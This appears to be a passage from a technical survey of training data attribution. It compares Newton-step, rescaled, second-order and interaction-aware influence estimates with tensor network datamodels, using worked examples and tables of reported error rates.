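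*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) bounds the Newton step's error using only local conditions. With a single parameter, suppose the curvature of the loss on the remaining data is at least $m$ within a distance $r$ of the point the Newton step reaches. Let $C$ be the largest change in curvature along the step, multiplied by the step's length. If $C/m<r$, the loss has a minimum within $C/m$ of that point.

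The W-shaped loss illustrates the theorem. The tilt does not change the curvature at $t=1$, so the Newton step equals the influence estimate. For a tilt of $0.1t$, the step ends at $t=0.95$. The curvature falls from 2 to 1.71 over the step, so $C$ is about 0.015, and the curvature is at least 1.65 within 0.01 of the endpoint. The theorem guarantees a minimum within 0.009 of the endpoint, and the true minimum is 0.004 away. For a tilt of $0.4t$, no $r$ satisfies the theorem's condition, which is correct because the right-hand valley no longer exists.

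Retraining finds the nearby minimum if the loss is convex. For a non-convex loss, the theorem proves only that this minimum exists, and retraining may end at a different one. For example, with the tilt of $0.1t$, a run starting at $t=0.05$ still ends in the other valley.

Rubinstein and Hopkins then work out how the errors grow for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Removing a random group of $k$ examples changes the parameters by roughly $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing their error rates by this amount gives the relative errors below, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

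| Estimate | Relative error for a random group |
|---|---|
| Influence function | $(k+d)/n$ |
| Rescaled | $(k+\sqrt{kd})/n$ |
| Doubly rescaled | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |
| Newton step | $\sqrt{kd}/n$ |

The influence function's error comes from the average leverage, $d/n$, and the share of the data removed, $k/n$. Rescaling corrects only for leverage. Removing a random half of a large dataset halves the total curvature, even if each example's leverage is tiny. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore introduce a doubly rescaled version, which also multiplies the sum by $n/(n-k)$.

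For the 3 and the 6, this gives $-2$, which overshoots the true change of $-1.5$. When estimating a mean, the second correction already accounts for all the lost curvature, so the first wrongly multiplies the estimate by $n/(n-1)$. That factor is 4/3 here but close to 1 with thousands of examples.

For random groups, the Newton step improves most on the influence function when $k$ and $d$ are very different. If $d=100k$, the influence function's error is about ten times the Newton step's. For the worst possible group of each size, the advantage is proven only when $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

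These rates require $n$ to be much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$, which excludes the high-leverage settings where rescaling helped most in the earlier experiments. The pattern may hold more widely, though. When examples were removed at random, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were much more accurate than the other two estimates, both in a simulation with 65,536 examples and 512 parameters and on film reviews represented by BERT features.

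### When there are few examples per parameter

Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, studies the high-leverage case, in which $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. An example's influence then depends on all the other training examples too, whereas with few parameters and a large sample it depends on that example alone. Cui shows that the distribution of influences over the training set still approaches a predictable shape. The result applies to Gaussian data and convex losses with a penalty on the parameters.

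Influence here means $n$ times the squared change in the parameters when one example is left out. Let $s$ be the score that a model trained without the example gives it. Adding the example to the training set moves this score to the value $r$ that minimises

$$V_1\,\ell(u)+\tfrac12(u-s)^2$$

over $u$, where $\ell$ is the example's loss and $V_1$ is the trace of the inverse Hessian divided by $n$. The influence is then $V_2\,\ell'(r)^2$, where $V_2$ is the same quantity for the squared inverse.

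For squared error, this implies that every example has nearly the same leverage, $V_1/(1+V_1)$. The influence function is then too small by the same factor everywhere, and its ranking is almost perfect. For logistic regression, the leverage is

$$\frac{bV_1}{1+bV_1},\qquad b=p(1-p),$$

which is highest for examples that the model is least sure about. These are the examples whose effects the influence function underestimates most.

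In a simulation with twice as many examples as parameters, the distribution of influences closely matched the prediction. Most examples had little influence, and a few had much more. Influence was highest on average near the decision boundary. Experiments on digits and chest X-rays, using features from a three-layer network, qualitatively supported this. The theory describes the training set as a whole and does not correct the score of any particular example.

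### Adding a second-order term

The Newton step can be approximated without inverting a new matrix for each group. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion in the data weights. (Basu also led the Iris experiments described earlier.) They increase the weights of the remaining examples as those of the group fall, so that the total stays constant. If the group $T$ contains a share $p$ of the data and has average Hessian $H_T$, the estimated change is

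$$\Delta\theta\approx\Delta_1-A\Delta_1,\qquad \Delta_1=\frac{1}{(1-p)n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in T}g_i,\qquad A=\frac{p}{1-p}\big(I-H^{-1}H_T\big).$$

The factor $1/(1-p)$ in the first-order part accounts for the smaller dataset, and the second-order part corrects for any difference between the group's curvature and the average. For the mean of four numbers, the two curvatures are equal, so $\Delta_1$ is already exact.

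The second-order formula keeps the first two terms of the series expansion of the full Newton step, $(I+A)^{-1}\Delta_1$. Suppose the group contains half the data and its curvature in some direction is 1.5 times the average. Then $A=-0.5$ in that direction, so the second-order formula multiplies $\Delta_1$ by 1.5, while the Newton step multiplies it by 2. The formula can also overcorrect. If a group with 60% of the data has no curvature in some direction, the formula multiplies $\Delta_1$ by $-0.5$, which reverses its sign. The correct factor, given by the Newton step, is 0.4.

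Basu and colleagues tested the formula on groups of up to 60% of the data. For logistic regression on MNIST, it improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 40% in almost every case where they removed over 36% of the images. It also improved the estimates for small groups when all the images came from a single class, because removing such a group changes the model in a consistent direction.

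The extra term is unreliable in a network with an indefinite Hessian. It applies $H^{-1}$ twice, so in a direction with curvature 0.01 it multiplies gradient noise by 10,000 instead of 100, before scaling by the group's own curvature. In a direction with negative curvature, the estimate it corrects already has the wrong sign. For example, if the overall curvature is $-0.1$ and a tenth of the data has curvature 0.4, the second-order formula shrinks $\Delta_1$ by 56% but leaves the sign wrong. A Newton step would also keep the wrong sign, because the remaining data have more negative curvature.

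The formula also omits the third derivative of the loss, and this omission caused all of the error in the W-shaped example. Basu and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, and added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. The first-order and second-order estimates were both too small and had no significant correlation with the results of retraining, though the second-order estimates were slightly better.

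*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* leaves the parameter estimate alone and adds the curvature of the test loss:

$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f^\top\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_f\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $f$ is the test loss, $H_f$ is its Hessian and $\Delta\theta$ is the ordinary influence estimate. In the four-number example, this removes the error from approximating the test loss but not the error in the estimated parameters.

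The extra term depends on pairs of examples, so the estimate no longer treats the effects of two near-duplicates as independent. Retraining tests used groups of similar examples and six combinations of dataset and model, including multilayer perceptrons and a ResNet-9. The new term gave the highest rank correlation in all six, up to 0.67 above the ordinary influence function. Adding Basu and colleagues' term to the new one either made little difference or reduced the correlation substantially. The tests measured average test loss, which is often nearly flat at the trained parameters, so its curvature may matter more than it would for a single prediction.

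Redundancy also matters when choosing data to add. The same paper used influence functions to select 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Picking the examples with the best individual scores gave an average of 57.3 over seven tasks, worse than 63.0 from random selection. Accounting for overlap between the chosen examples raised the average to 66.9.

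### Predictors that are not additive

Some interactions are invisible to any method that starts from single removals. Suppose sources 1 and 2 both teach one fact, sources 3 and 4 both teach another, and a question requires both facts. Writing $z_j=1$ if source $j$ is in the training data and 0 otherwise, the model answers correctly when

$$v=(z_1+z_2-z_1z_2)(z_3+z_4-z_3z_4)$$

equals 1. Starting from all four sources, removing any one changes nothing. All the leave-one-out effects are therefore zero, and dividing zero by one minus leverage still gives zero. But removing sources 1 and 2 together makes the model fail.

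Fitting the scores to many subsets does not solve the problem either. Under any additive rule, the predictions for $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$ have the same sum as those for $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, because each pair of subsets contains every source once. The true sums are 0 and 2. The best additive fit over all 16 subsets explains only 57% of the variance.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use the two pairs to illustrate a predictor that can represent such interactions. Like the linear datamodels described earlier, it learns from the results of training on many subsets instead of from gradients. One version is a sum of $R$ products,

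$$\hat v(z)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{rj}+\beta_{rj}z_j),$$

where $d$ is now the number of sources. A product can involve every source at once, yet the function has only $2dR$ parameters, whereas a table of all subsets would have $2^d$ entries. Four products reproduce the two-pairs example exactly. Another version, called a tensor train, multiplies a chain of small matrices and works best when related sources are next to each other in the chain.

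In the main experiment, 24 sources covered steps of a reasoning task, with several sources covering the same step. Heidari and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each chosen subset of sources. The table shows the normalised squared error on unseen subsets.

| Predictor | 512 subsets | 1,024 subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.687 | 0.669 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.467 | 0.348 |
| Kernel regression | 0.386 | 0.257 |
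| Sum of products | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 |

Doubling the number of training runs barely reduced the additive predictor's error, which suggests that the error is mostly bias. The tensor train also best predicted the effect of removing all the sources for one step.

Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain the kind of structure their method represents well, and the method's advantage was smaller on other tasks. When they fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on facts about sports and music, the sum of products raised $R^2$ from 0.58 to 0.67. On news classification, the best method depended on the number of training runs available.

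The method is also much coarser than influence functions. It takes hundreds of training runs to describe 24 sources, whereas an influence function can score a million individual examples from one trained model. The method is therefore practical mainly for questions about a few large sources, where retraining is feasible and the sources are likely to overlap.
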